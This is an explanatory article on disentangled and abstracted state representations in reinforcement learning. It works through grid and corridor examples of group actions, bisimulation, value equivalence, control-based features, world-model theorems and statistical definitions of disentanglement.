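# Disentangled representations in reinforcement learning: what makes a good internal representation of an environment

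## Environments, observations and the agent's internal representation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to make decisions that earn it reward. The agent may be a program that plays a video game, steers a simulated car or controls a robot arm. It seldom has direct access to all the facts it needs to decide well. Instead, it receives sensor readings, often camera images, and uses them to compute an internal representation of its environment, usually a list of numbers. It then chooses its actions based on this representation. Roughly, a representation is disentangled when aspects of the environment that can vary independently, such as an object's position and its colour, are stored in separate parts of the list. Researchers disagree about how to define this exactly and how much it helps an agent.

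### The reinforcement learning loop

An agent and its environment interact in steps. At each step, the environment is in some world state, its true condition at that moment. The agent's sensors deliver an observation, such as an image, which the agent uses to update its internal representation. The policy, a rule that maps representations to actions, then selects an action such as "move right". The world state changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes w for the world state, o for the observation and z for the internal representation, and work on disentanglement uses the same letters.

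The agent's goal is to learn a policy with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards usually count for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 at the start. The representation is not part of this goal, but it matters because a policy can respond only to what the representation contains, and because some representations make a good policy much easier to learn.

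In the simplest textbook case, the observation reveals the world state completely. Camera images are harder to work with, partly because one image may contain too little information to identify the state. Murphy gives the example of an image of a door. Many places in a building may produce the same image, and each may require a different action. This is called perceptual aliasing.

An image also contains far more numbers than are needed to make a decision. Echchahed and Castro (2025) report in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that methods that learn a policy directly from pixels use data less efficiently as environments grow more complex, and generalise worse even after minor changes. The methods they survey instead learn an encoder, a function from observations to compact representations, and the policy takes the encoder's output as its input.

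### From world state to representation

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) describes a grid world containing a single object. The object can move horizontally or vertically and change colour in a fixed cycle. The edges wrap around, so an object that steps off the right-hand side reappears on the left. If the grid has four columns, four rows and four colours, each numbered from 0 to 3, three numbers specify the world state. For example, (3, 1, 2) means column 3, row 1, colour 2. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 world states. Column, row and colour are this world's factors of variation, the aspects that can each change while the others stay fixed.

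Now suppose the agent sees the grid as an image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. Each observation then uses 3,072 numbers to distinguish 64 states, and none of those numbers is the object's column. When the object moves one square to the right, one block of pixels changes to the background colour and another changes to the object's colour. Each pixel's value depends on the object's column, row and colour together.

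Higgins and colleagues describe the route from world to representation with two maps. The first, b: W → O, leads from the set of world states to the set of observations; in the grid it is the program that draws the picture. The second, h: O → Z, leads from observations to representations, and this is the encoder. Chained together they give

f(w) = h(b(w)),

a map f: W → Z that goes straight from the world to the representation. Only h belongs to the agent. Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2025), in *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, stress that an agent builds its representation from what its sensors deliver and never from the world state itself. The agent therefore cannot compute f directly, since it never receives w. The map is a tool for the theorist, who wants to compare the structure of the world with the structure of the representation.

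The map b can lose information that no encoder can recover from the image alone. If a pillar hides one square of the grid, an object on that square produces the same picture in all four colours, so four world states share one observation and hence one representation. Memory often helps, which is why Echchahed and Castro define the encoder over a sequence of observations. Agents for Atari games commonly receive the last few frames together. An agent that can move its camera can look behind the pillar. Without the pillar, every world state has its own picture, so one image is enough.

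### Autoencoders and world models

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks that learns a compact code without labels. The encoder turns an input x into a short list of numbers z, the decoder turns z back into a reconstruction x̂, and training adjusts both networks to minimize the reconstruction error, for instance the average of ‖x − x̂‖². Chen (2026), in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, presents the autoencoder as an extension of principal component analysis, an older method that compresses data onto a flat subspace such as a line or a plane. Neural networks can also follow curved surfaces. *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) explains that the middle layer, which holds the code, must be narrow to keep the network from merely copying its input. This layer is called the bottleneck, and for the grid pictures it might hold three numbers in place of 3,072.

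A variational autoencoder replaces the single code for each input with a small cloud of possible codes. In the standard version that Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, set out, the encoder produces a mean and a spread for each number in the code, training draws a code at random from the normal distributions they define, and the decoder has to reconstruct the input from that draw. The method also needs a prior p(z), a fixed distribution over codes, typically a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread 1 in every coordinate. Training maximises the evidence lower bound,

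E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

which never exceeds the log-probability that the model assigns to x. Here q(z | x) is the encoder's cloud. The first term is high when reconstructions are accurate. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty that grows as the cloud departs from the prior. A coordinate with mean 0 and spread 1 for every input costs nothing and carries no information; one with mean 3 and spread 0.1 costs about 6.3 in natural-log units. Without the penalty, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out, the model could give each input its own narrow, distant point. The penalty pushes the clouds together, with the aim that neighbouring codes decode to similar outputs.

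An encoder represents the present state of the environment, and a world model also predicts what comes next. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a broad use of the term, for general-purpose simulators that support reasoning about causes and hypothetical cases, from the narrow use common in reinforcement learning. In the narrow sense, a world model is a learned transition function together with a reward predictor. Given the current representation and the agent's action, it predicts the next representation and the reward. The prediction has to take the action into account. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) does not count a video generator as a world model merely because its images look plausible. In the grid, a model that drew convincing pictures but placed the object in the same square after "left" and after "right" would not qualify, because its prediction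 does not depend on the action.

Dreamer, the algorithm in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), trains a policy using a learned world model. In the world model, an encoder turns each image into a representation. A sequence model carries forward a memory of earlier representations and actions, and a dynamics predictor uses this memory to estimate the next representation before the next image arrives. Other networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and a decoder reconstructs the image, which keeps the representations informative. The policy trains on sequences of predicted representations instead of images, so it cannot learn to use a feature of the environment that the world model has dropped.

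### What to keep and how to arrange it

The designer of such a system must choose which features of the environment the representation should keep. Echchahed and Castro illustrate this choice with a simulated car in a busy city. The positions and speeds of other vehicles, the traffic lights and the movements of pedestrians affect how the car should drive, but the camera also records irrelevant details such as the colour of the buildings and the species of the roadside trees. The agent cannot learn the best policy if the representation keeps too little information, but keeping too much slows learning.

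The arrangement of the features is a separate matter, because two representations can hold exactly the same information in different forms. Higgins, Racanière and Rezende (2022), in *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence*, compare this with the adoption of decimal notation, which made many calculations easier without adding anything to the information in the numbers. The grid allows many such forms:

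- The code (column, row, colour) gives each factor its own place.
- A single number from 0 to 63, computed as 16 × column + 4 × row + colour, loses nothing either. It turns (3, 1, 2) into 54, and a reader who wants the colour has to divide by 4 and take the remainder.
- The code (column + colour, column − colour, row) turns (3, 1, 2) into (5, 1, 1). Column and colour are both recoverable, but each is spread over two entries.

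A sufficiently flexible decoder could produce the correct picture from any of these codes, so one cannot tell from a low reconstruction error which code a network has learned. The basic variational autoencoder narrows the choice somewhat through its prior, but as Higgins and colleagues note in the 2022 review, it places no other explicit requirement on the code's form.

### Groups and group actions in the grid

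We can describe a world's structure by the changes it can undergo, without reference to any particular code. In the grid, these changes are transformations such as "one step right" or "two steps up and one colour on". A set of transformations is a group if doing any two in sequence gives a member of the set, "do nothing" is a member, and every member has an inverse in the set that undoes it. (Bracketing a longer sequence differently must also not change the result, which always holds for transformations.) The horizontal moves form a group with four members: zero, one, two or three steps right. Four steps right lead back to the start, so two steps followed by three have the same effect as one. One step left has the same effect as three steps right, so moving left adds no new member.

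The members of the group do not match the agent's actions one to one. Dean and colleagues use a still smaller wrap-around world, a two-by-two grid in which the agent can move up, down, left or right or stay put. With only two rows, up and down always lead to the same square, so they produce the same transformation. Left and right coincide in the same way. The five actions therefore produce three distinct transformations. The group's fourth member is a vertical move followed by a horizontal one, which no single action achieves.

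A group action is a rule that specifies what each member of a group does to each element of a set. It is different from an agent's action, which the agent chooses. "Do nothing" must leave every element unchanged, and applying two members in turn must have the same effect as applying their combination. One group can act on several sets. For example, "one step right" acts on world states by moving the object. It can also act on codes of the form (column, row, colour) by adding 1 to the first entry, except that 3 becomes 0. Because the same group can act on both sets, we can compare a world with a representation of it.

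The full group of the grid is a direct product of three smaller groups, one for horizontal moves, one for vertical moves and one for colour changes. Each transformation combines one member from each group, for instance one step right, two steps up and three colours forward. Each smaller group has four members, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 transformations. The three members can be chosen independently, and applying them in any order gives the same result.

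Not every group splits this way. Rotating a square picture by quarter-turns, with or without a left-right flip, gives eight transformations. A flip followed by a clockwise quarter-turn takes the top left corner to the bottom right, while the same steps in reverse order leave it at the top left. Because the order of rotations and flips matters, the group is not the direct product of the two. Order may still matter within one component of a direct product. Higgins and colleagues describe three cubes and three pyramids on three tables, with one of each per table. Two rearrangements of the cubes can give different results in different orders, but moving the cubes before or after the pyramids makes no difference.

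### Invariant and equivariant codes

A code is invariant under a set of transformations if they leave it unchanged: F(g·w) = F(w) for every transformation g and every world state w, where g·w is the world state after g. For example, a code for the grid could consist of the colour alone. The world state (3, 1, 2) then has the code 2, as do the 15 other world states with that colour. Moving the object doesn't change the code, so no later computation can recover the position from it. An agent whose reward depends on turning the object a certain colour still has all the information it needs, but an agent that has to bring the object to column 0 cannot tell from this code when the object has arrived.

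An equivariant code changes in step with the world. The condition is

f(g·w) = g·f(w).

Transforming the world and then encoding it should give the same code as encoding it first and then applying the group action to that code. For example, suppose the code is (column, row, colour) and an object at (3, 1, 2) moves one step right. The object wraps around to column 0, and the new picture is encoded as (0, 1, 2). Applying the rule "add 1 to the first entry, and turn 3 into 0" to the old code also gives (0, 1, 2). The code still contains the object's position, and the agent can work out the effect of the move without a new picture. The group action on codes is therefore the sort of transition rule that a world model has to learn.

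A code can also hold some information about position and still fail the condition. One example is a code that is 1 when the object is in column 0 and 0 otherwise. When the object moves one step right, a code of 0 becomes 1 if the object was in column 3 but stays 0 if it was in column 1, so no rule can compute the new code from the old code alone.

The equation alone does not guarantee that a code retains position. The colour-only code also satisfies it, provided that moves act on codes by leaving them unchanged. The two codes differ in whether a move changes the code as a whole. In the code (column, row, colour), colour is invariant under moves but column and row are not, so the complete list retains everything.

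An agent can turn an equivariant code into an invariant one by dropping entries, but not the reverse. Higgins and colleagues argue in the 2018 paper that equivariance is the better aim when one representation must serve many tasks and nobody knows in advance which transformations will be irrelevant. The argument is weaker for an agent with one fixed task, which may learn faster without the entries that task doesn't need.

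Equivariance does not determine how a code arranges the factors. When every world state has its own code, one can always construct a matching group action by looking up the world state a code stands for, transforming that state and encoding the result. The single number from 0 to 63 is therefore equivariant, although steps right, steps up and colour changes all alter it. So is (column + colour, column − colour, row), where a step right and a change of colour each alter the first two entries. The symmetry-based definition of disentanglement, proposed by Higgins and colleagues in 2018, also requires the representation to split into independent parts, each of which changes under only one factor of the group. These parts need not be single entries of the list. They are single entries in (column, row, colour), but in (column + colour, column − colour, row) they are directions: a change of column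 moves the code along (1, 1, 0), a change of colour along (1, −1, 0) and a change of row along (0, 0, 1). Both codes therefore meet the requirement. The single number, taken as a point on a line, does not, because a line has only one direction and the three factors each need their own.

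## Theories of which features a representation must keep

A representation merges two world states when it gives them the same code. Merging speeds up learning because what an agent learns in one state also applies to the other, but it does harm when the states require different decisions. Reinforcement learning theorists have proposed several rules for when merging is safe, which differ in how much the merged states must have in common.

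These theories all describe the environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of world states, a set of agent actions, a reward R(w, a) for taking action a in world state w, and a probability T(w′ | w, a) for each possible next state w′. The past affects the next state only through the present state and action. The discount factor, γ, multiplies a reward once for each step it is delayed.

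### A corridor with a flickering light

A small example shows how far the rules diverge. A corridor has five squares, numbered −2 to 2 from left to right. The agent can step left or right, and stepping into the wall at either end leaves it where it is. Entering square 0 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent starts in either waiting room A, where both actions take it to square −2, or waiting room B, where both take it to square 2. At every step, a light is on or off with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The seven locations and two light conditions make 14 world states.

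The best policy is to head for the middle. It collects the reward immediately from squares −1 and 1, one step later from the ends of the corridor, and two steps later from the waiting rooms, so with γ = 0.9 their values are 1, 0.9 and 0.81 respectively.

### Equal rewards and transitions

Bisimulation is the strictest of the rules. Computer scientists first used it to compare processes without rewards, and Givan, Dean and Greig extended it to Markov decision processes in 2003. It sorts the states into classes, and each class becomes one code. The survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) gives the condition in roughly this form: two states w₁ and w₂ belong together if, for every agent action a and every class c,

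R(w₁, a) = R(w₂, a) and Σ T(w′ | w₁, a) = Σ T(w′ | w₂, a),

where both sums run over the states w′ in c. Every agent action must earn the same reward in both states and have the same chance of leading to each class.

The condition refers to the very classes it defines, so one cannot check it pair by pair. The usual way round this is to start with a few large classes and split them until the condition holds. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, adapted such a method from the theory of automata, and designed it to work on descriptions in terms of features without listing every state. In the corridor, the splitting takes three rounds:

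1. Only in square −1 does "right" earn a reward, and only in square 1 does "left" earn one. Each of these squares gets its own class, and the other five places share a third.
2. From square −2, "right" leads to the class of square −1. From square 2, "left" leads to the class of square 1. Both ends of the corridor split off, which leaves the two rooms and the middle together.
3. Room A leads to square −2, room B leads to square 2, and nothing more happens in the middle. These three separate as well.

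The light never causes a split because each place has the same rewards and onward probabilities whether the light is on or off. The 14 states reduce to seven classes.

This process starts from differences in reward. If the corridor contained no reward, the first round would leave all 14 states in one class, every action would lead back to that class, and no later round would split it. An agent that applied bisimulation before finding any reward would therefore discard its own position, which it needs to search for one.

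Exact equality is also fragile, because a tiny difference in one probability is enough to keep two states apart. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, work with a tolerant version in which rewards and class probabilities may differ by up to η. They cite a bound on the value an agent can lose by planning with the merged states:

loss ≤ (2η + 2γ(N − 1)η) / (1 − γ)²,

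where N is the number of classes. The bound is loose. With seven classes, γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of only 0.001, it permits a loss of 1.28, more than the whole reward in the corridor.

Starre and colleagues also found a complication for agents that learn from merged states as they go. What happens after a merged state depends on which of its member states the agent is in, which in turn depends on what happened before. Successive samples are therefore not independent, although most proofs that an agent will learn an accurate model assume that they are. Starre and colleagues repaired the proof for one exploration algorithm, R-MAX, using a mathematical tool that allows for this dependence.

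### Equality after relabelling the agent's actions

Squares −1 and 1 are mirror images, and an agent that has learned to step right in one might well reuse this knowledge in the other. Bisimulation rules this out because it compares "right" with "right". Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, allow the comparison to pair different agent actions. A homomorphism from the original process to a smaller one consists of a map f from states to states and, for each state w, a map g_w that relabels the agent actions available there. It must satisfy

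T′(f(w), g_w(a), f(w′)) = Σ T(w″ | w, a) and R′(f(w), g_w(a)) = R(w, a),

where T′ and R′ belong to the smaller process and the sum runs over all states w″ that f merges with w′.

In the corridor, the agent's relabelled actions are "towards the middle" and "away from it". Squares −1 and 1 merge, as do the two ends and the two rooms, and the code again omits the light. Four states remain, one for each distance from the goal. This code is invariant under a group with two members, "do nothing" and "reflect the corridor".

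Ravindran and Barto give the example of a square grid with its goal in one corner. Stepping east from a square below the diagonal is equivalent to stepping north from its mirror image, and without relabelling the actions, no squares could be merged. They proved that an optimal policy for the smaller process is also optimal in the original once its actions are translated back. However, the translation needs information that the merged representation lacks. An agent that has decided to move "towards the middle" must still know which side it is on to choose between left and right, so it has to store the side separately.

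Real environments are rarely perfectly symmetric. For these cases, Ravindran and Barto average the behaviour of the merged pairs and bound the resulting loss by

(2 / (1 − γ)) · (K_r + (γ / (1 − γ)) · δ_r · K_p / 2).

Here K_r is the largest error in a reward, K_p is the largest total error in the transition probabilities from one state, and δ_r is the range of rewards. Suppose that eastward steps succeed 90% of the time and northward steps 80%, and the smaller process uses 85% for both. Then K_p is 0.1. If the rewards are exact and range from 0 to 1, and γ = 0.9, the bound on the loss is 9, while the most any policy could collect is 10. The actual loss may still be zero, because the best policy depends only on which choice has the higher value.

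### Equal values or equal best actions

Other rules compare the consequences of a decision for reward and ignore the route by which they come about. They use the action value Q*(w, a), the expected discounted reward when the agent takes a in state w and acts optimally from then on. Li, Walsh and Littman arranged these rules with bisimulation in a hierarchy in 2006, which Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise. Below bisimulation come four rules, each of which permits every merger that the one before it permits:

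- Equal values under every policy: Q^π(w₁, a) = Q^π(w₂, a) for every agent action a and every policy π, where Q^π is the value of taking a and then following π.
- Equal optimal values: Q*(w₁, a) = Q*(w₂, a) for every a.
- Equal best action and value: some agent action a* is optimal in both states, and Q*(w₁, a*) = Q*(w₂, a*).
- Equal best action: some a* is optimal in both states, whatever it is worth.

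The waiting rooms show the difference between the first two rules. Under the policy "always go left", an agent from room A stays at the left end forever, while an agent from room B reaches the goal, so the rooms have different values under that policy. An agent that acts optimally gets 0.81 from either room, so the rooms can merge under a rule that requires only equal optimal values. The relabelling rule differs in another way and does not fit between any two of the others.

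| Rule | States left in the corridor |
|---|---|
| No merging | 14 |
| Bisimulation | 7 |
| Bisimulation with relabelled agent actions | 4 |
| Equal values under every policy | 7 |
| Equal optimal values | 6 |
| Equal best action and value | 6 |
| Equal best action | 2 |

The last rule leaves two states, one where the agent should go right and one where it should go left. The rooms and the middle can be merged into either state, because the choice of action doesn't matter there.

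Walsh and colleagues give a grid world in which the rules of equal optimal values and equal best actions with values keep different features. Besides its horizontal and vertical position, the agent has a colour and a counter, each with d possible settings. It can advance the counter for a fixed penalty, or the colour for a penalty that depends on the present colour, but neither is ever worth doing. The rule of equal optimal values must still keep the colour, because the value of advancing it depends on the present colour, so the number of states grows in proportion to d. The rule of equal best actions with values keeps only the position, so the number of states stays fixed as d grows.

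The loosest rule can cause problems even when the task stays the same. Suppose the left branch of a fork leads to a reward of 10 and the right branch to a reward of 1. The best action in both branches is "forward", so the rule merges them. An agent that already knows the route can still turn left and then go forward, but an agent that has to work out the route can't tell which turn is better, because both lead to the same code and neither earns an immediate reward. Walsh and colleagues report that planning with any of the stricter rules in the hierarchy yields an optimal policy for the original process, whereas planning with the equal-best-action rule can fail.

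They also found that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values from experience, converges to an optimal policy under bisimulation and under both rules that match the values of all the agent's actions. When the merged states share only the best action and its value, the estimates may never converge unless the agent explores according to a fixed policy, but the action with the highest estimate is still optimal.

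### Models that predict values correctly

The rules so far decide which states to merge. One can also put the requirement on a world model and ask only that its errors do not affect the values an agent computes with it. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define this by means of the Bellman update. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state, the update is

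(B_π v)(w) = Σ_a π(a | w) · [R(w, a) + γ Σ_{w′} T(w′ | w, a) v(w′)].

A Bellman update computes the value of the current state from the immediate reward and v, a function that estimates the values of the next states. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of such functions, if its rewards and transitions give the same updates as the environment's for every policy and function in those sets.

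A model of the corridor might wrongly send the agent from room B to the left end. If v consists of the optimal values, this error makes no difference, because both ends are worth 0.9 and the update for room B is 0.81, as in the true corridor. The error shows up if the set also includes a function that is 1 at the left end and 0 elsewhere, because the model's update for room B is then 0.9 instead of 0. Functions of this kind isolate individual transition probabilities, so if the sets contain all policies and all functions, only an exact model passes.

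A designer can thus choose how much the model must get right. Grimm and colleagues argue that a model with limited capacity should use that capacity for what planning needs. They see the same principle behind several successful programs, including MuZero, which plans with a learned model that is not trained to reconstruct images. *Proper Value Equivalence*, a 2021 sequel, contrasts this approach with classical model learning and raises the concern that classical methods may model irrelevant aspects of the environment because they ignore how the model will be used.

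### What a change of reward costs

Each of these simplifications depends on the reward. Suppose the reward moves to the left end of the corridor, the episode now ends there, and the middle becomes an ordinary square. Room A then has a value of 1 and room B about 0.66, but a code that merged the rooms because their optimal values used to be equal cannot represent the difference. Neither can a value-equivalent model that sends both rooms to the left end.

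The mirror-symmetric code does worse because it gives squares −1 and 1 the same code, so the agent must make the same decision in both. It should now move away from the middle from square −1 and towards it from square 1. The seven bisimulation classes still work because they record every place. They fail if the new reward depends on the light, for instance if the agent earns it only by arriving while the light is on. A rule that chooses features based on one reward cannot guarantee that it keeps the features another reward will require.

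### Dividing features by control and by reward

A different line of work sorts features by their relation to the agent. In *Denoised MDPs* (2022), Wang and colleagues divide information along two lines, whether the agent can control it and whether it bears on reward. For the simulated car in a busy city, the four groups might contain:

- the car's own position and speed, which the agent controls and which affect its reward;
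- the traffic lights, which affect its reward but are beyond its control;
- the cabin lamp, if the agent can switch it on and off to no effect on the reward;
- the species of the roadside trees, which it can neither change nor profit from.

Wang and colleagues count information as useful if it is both controllable and relevant to reward. In *CausalDreamer*, Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026) instead train a world model that keeps all four groups in separate parts.

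An agent can safely ignore a feature u that it cannot influence if u has no effect on how the features it does influence, c, change, and the reward is a sum, R = R₁(c, a) + R₂(u). The second term then adds the same amount whatever policy the agent follows, so it does not affect which policy is best. A traffic light does not meet these conditions, because the penalty for driving into a junction on red depends on the light and the car's position together and cannot be written as a sum of two separate terms. A method that dropped the light merely because the car cannot change it would leave the agent unable to tell when to stop. A correct division therefore groups the light with the car's position, although the agent controls only the position.

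Lamb and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a representation should keep what the agent can control, without using reward as a criterion. They train the representation with an inverse model, a network that receives the codes of two observations and predicts which agent action led from the earlier one towards the later one. Features that the agent never influences, such as moving clouds, do not help with this prediction, so limiting the code's capacity favors leaving them out.

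The two observations should be more than one step apart. Suppose an agent can walk freely along a corridor of five squares, again numbered −2 to 2. A code that records only the remainder when the position is divided by three gives squares −2 and 1 the same value. This code is still enough to identify the action in any single step, because a step right always raises the remainder by one (with 2 followed by 0) and a step left always lowers it. Even a bump against the wall is identifiable, since the two ends have different remainders. But the code is not always enough to identify the first of three steps. An agent that got from −2 to 1 must have started by going right, and one that got from 1 to −2 by going left, but the inverse model receives the same pair of codes in both cases. To predict correctly, it needs a code that distinguishes the squares, which is why Lamb and colleagues used observations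 several steps apart.

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue for a related approach in *Representation World Model*. They draw a straight line between the codes of two observations and train an inverse model to recover the agent's actions from neighbouring points along it. This training prevents every observation from getting the same code, because the inverse model would then have to output different actions for identical inputs. Their agent reached an average success rate of 98.25% on four continuous-control tasks. These tasks require the agent to bring a scene into a target configuration, so we can learn little from the results about features outside its control.

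A control-only code omits features that the agent can't influence, even when the agent needs them to earn reward. If the corridor's reward is available only while the light is on, the agent has to see the light to know whether to step into the middle or wait. The light flickers regardless of what the agent does, so the code leaves it out. Adding reward to the criterion would bring the light back, but it would also tie the code to that particular reward.

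### What an agent with many goals must know

All these rules specify what an agent may leave out. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead proves a lower limit on what an agent must have learned if it can achieve many different goals.

Their agent receives a goal along with the history of states so far, and chooses an agent action. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a certain state eventually or at the very next step, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent counts as competent at depth n if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem assumes that the agent observes the world state completely and never chooses at random. The environment must have finitely many states, at least two agent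 actions, transition probabilities that stay fixed, and a route from every state to every other. (The corridor with the waiting rooms does not qualify, because no route leads back to them.)

From the choices of such an agent alone, one can compute an estimate T̂ of every transition probability T, with an error of at most

√( 2T(1 − T) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with probability 0.3 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.10 at depth 50 and about 0.01 at depth 5,000. Even an agent that fails often must have learned an accurate model if its failure rate stays the same on long enough goals.

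The proof works by giving the agent a choice of bets. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with unknown probability p. The agent can meet its goal in two ways. It can first step left, in which case the door must open at most k times in 20 presses, or first step right, in which case the door must open more than k times. The agent cannot influence the outcome of a press, so only its first step matters, and a good agent chooses the more probable side. If p is 0.35, an optimal agent steps right for every k up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. The value of k at which it switches to left, divided by 20, is an estimate of p. A less reliable agent may switch a little early or late, and more presses make the estimate finer.

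These bets are unusual goals, close to direct questions about a probability. The theorem does not apply to an agent that is poor at these bets, even if it is good at ordinary tasks. Richens and colleagues tested how much this matters in a random environment with 20 states and five agent actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the competence condition. A simplified version of the extraction method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

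The theorem also does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues constructed such an agent that is optimal for every next-step goal whatever the transition probabilities are, so those probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices. The theorem's guarantee can also be weak for rare transitions, because the error it permits can be large compared with a small probability.

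*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that see only part of the world state. For deterministic agents that observe everything, goals with two alternatives are enough, and the error shrinks faster, roughly as (log n)/n.

The extension to partial observation is weaker than it sounds because its goals refer to true world states, which the agent may be unable to recognise. The agent can therefore achieve a goal without noticing. It may even wander at random after the first step, since it has unlimited time. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead, and might also fail if slow success counted for less.

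The theorem means that an agent competent at goals about the light must have learned how the light behaves, even if no reward has ever depended on it. The result concerns the agent's policy as a whole. It does not show that the representation z contains this knowledge, that the agent plans with it, or that independent features occupy separate parts of z.

### Task-specific or general-purpose representations

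Whether to build a representation for one task or for many depends partly on how hard each is to learn and run. Grimm and colleagues favour building for one task because a simpler model can save memory and computation without performing worse on that task. Yuan and colleagues add that a representation trained to predict future observations keeps whatever helps with the prediction, including details that are irrelevant to what the agent should do. The theorem of Richens and colleagues also gives some support to the narrow choice. If general competence requires an accurate model of the environment, then training a general agent is at least as hard as learning such a model, which may be infeasible for much of the real world.

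The argument for a general-purpose representation, as for an equivariant code, is that designers often do not know the later tasks. In the corridor, every code derived from the original reward failed on some new reward, and an agent that has dropped a feature must return to the environment to learn about it. An agent with an accurate model could work out a good policy for a new goal without further experience. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent must learn such a model to handle long and varied goals, whatever the training method.

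Much of this disagreement depends on how varied the agent's tasks will be. The theorem does not imply that a single-purpose agent needs a full model, and the reductions in model detail that Grimm and colleagues describe hold only for the policies and functions chosen in advance.

Between the two extremes, a designer can derive the representation from a sample of tasks. Walsh and colleagues proposed solving several tasks, finding the features that matter in each, and keeping every feature that matters in at least one. They acknowledge that if the sample is small or a new task is unusual, these features may not be enough to find the best policy. Value equivalence allows something similar with a larger set of functions, and *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) treats the single-reward version as its narrowest case.

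## Competing definitions of disentanglement

After choosing which features of the environment a representation should keep, a designer must still decide how to arrange them. Researchers widely agree that independent features should have separate places in the code, but *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) reports that they have no shared definition of disentanglement. They disagree mainly about what makes features independent. Column and colour might count as independent because knowing one does not help in guessing the other, because an agent can change one without changing the other, or because an outside experimenter could. Each view has its own formula, and the formulas sometimes favour different codes for the same world.

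### Statistical independence

The oldest formula concerns probabilities. Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, took up an idea that Barlow and colleagues had put forward in 1989, the factorial code. A code with entries z₁, …, zₙ is factorial if it loses no information about the input and its entries are statistically independent:

P(z₁, …, zₙ) = P(z₁) · P(z₂) · … · P(zₙ).

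If all 64 states of the grid world with four columns, four rows and four colours are equally probable, the code (column, row, colour) is factorial, because each combination has probability 1/4 · 1/4 · 1/4 = 1/64.

Schmidhuber hoped that factorial codes, whose entries are statistically independent, would divide an image into meaningful units. When an image contains several objects that move independently, neighbouring pixels of the same object are correlated, so a factorial code cannot give each pixel its own entry. It needs entries for something more abstract, such as each object's position. To find these codes, Schmidhuber paired each entry with a predictor, a network that learns to estimate the entry from all the others, and trained the encoder to make the predictors fail.

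*Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) assumes that the factors that explain the data tend to vary independently and that only a few change from one observation to the next, which makes this approach plausible. It recommends separating as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as practical.

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, turned the assumption into a training method by adding a single number, β, to the objective of the variational autoencoder:

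E[log p(o | z)] − β · KL(q(z | o) ‖ p(z)).

The coefficient β multiplies the penalty for codes that depart from the prior, and β = 1 gives the ordinary variational autoencoder. With β = 4, the penalty for a coordinate with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.1 is about 25 instead of 6.3, so the coordinate has to improve the reconstruction much more to offset it.

Higgins and colleagues hypothesised that a tight limit on information and a prior with independent coordinates would lead the network to use one coordinate per independent factor. They trained the network on photographs of celebrities with β = 250, and it learned separate coordinates for the direction of the face, the emotion and the hair style. In an ordinary variational autoencoder, the coordinate that turned the face also changed the emotion, the glasses and the apparent gender. However, a high β made the reconstructions lose fine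 detail.

The benefit does not always appear. In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) trained an ordinary network and one with β = 6 on pictures of a teapot, then scored how nearly each coordinate captured a single factor. With linear predictors, the ordinary network scored 0.67 and the β = 6 network scored 0.66. With more flexible predictors, they scored 0.86 and 0.90, respectively.

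Independent entries need not match the factors, as Higgins and colleagues warned in the β-VAE paper. In the grid, one can replace the colour entry by colour + column, wrapping round after 3. The new entry takes each of its four values equally often whatever the column is, so the code is still factorial and loses nothing. Yet one step to the right now changes two entries. (Locatello and colleagues later proved a general theorem about this ambiguity.)

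Correlated factors cause worse trouble, because the formula then penalizes the code that gives each factor its own entry. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of body height and foot length. Suppose the two are jointly normal, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. Their sum and difference are then independent, so a factorial code stores overall size (the sum) in one entry and proportion (the difference) in the other. A change in foot length alone alters both entries.

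Träuble and colleagues proved that, under some smoothness conditions, a model with independent coordinates can match the true distribution of data with correlated factors only if its code is entangled. If such a model gave height and foot length one coordinate each, it would generate many tall people with tiny feet, who are rare in the data, and so assign too little probability to the people who do occur. They also trained 4,260 models, many of them on images with artificial correlations. In one set of images, the size of an object was strongly correlated with the viewing angle. Even the best of the 180 models trained on these images, by a common metric, mixed size and angle in two coordinates, one running along the correlation and the other across it.

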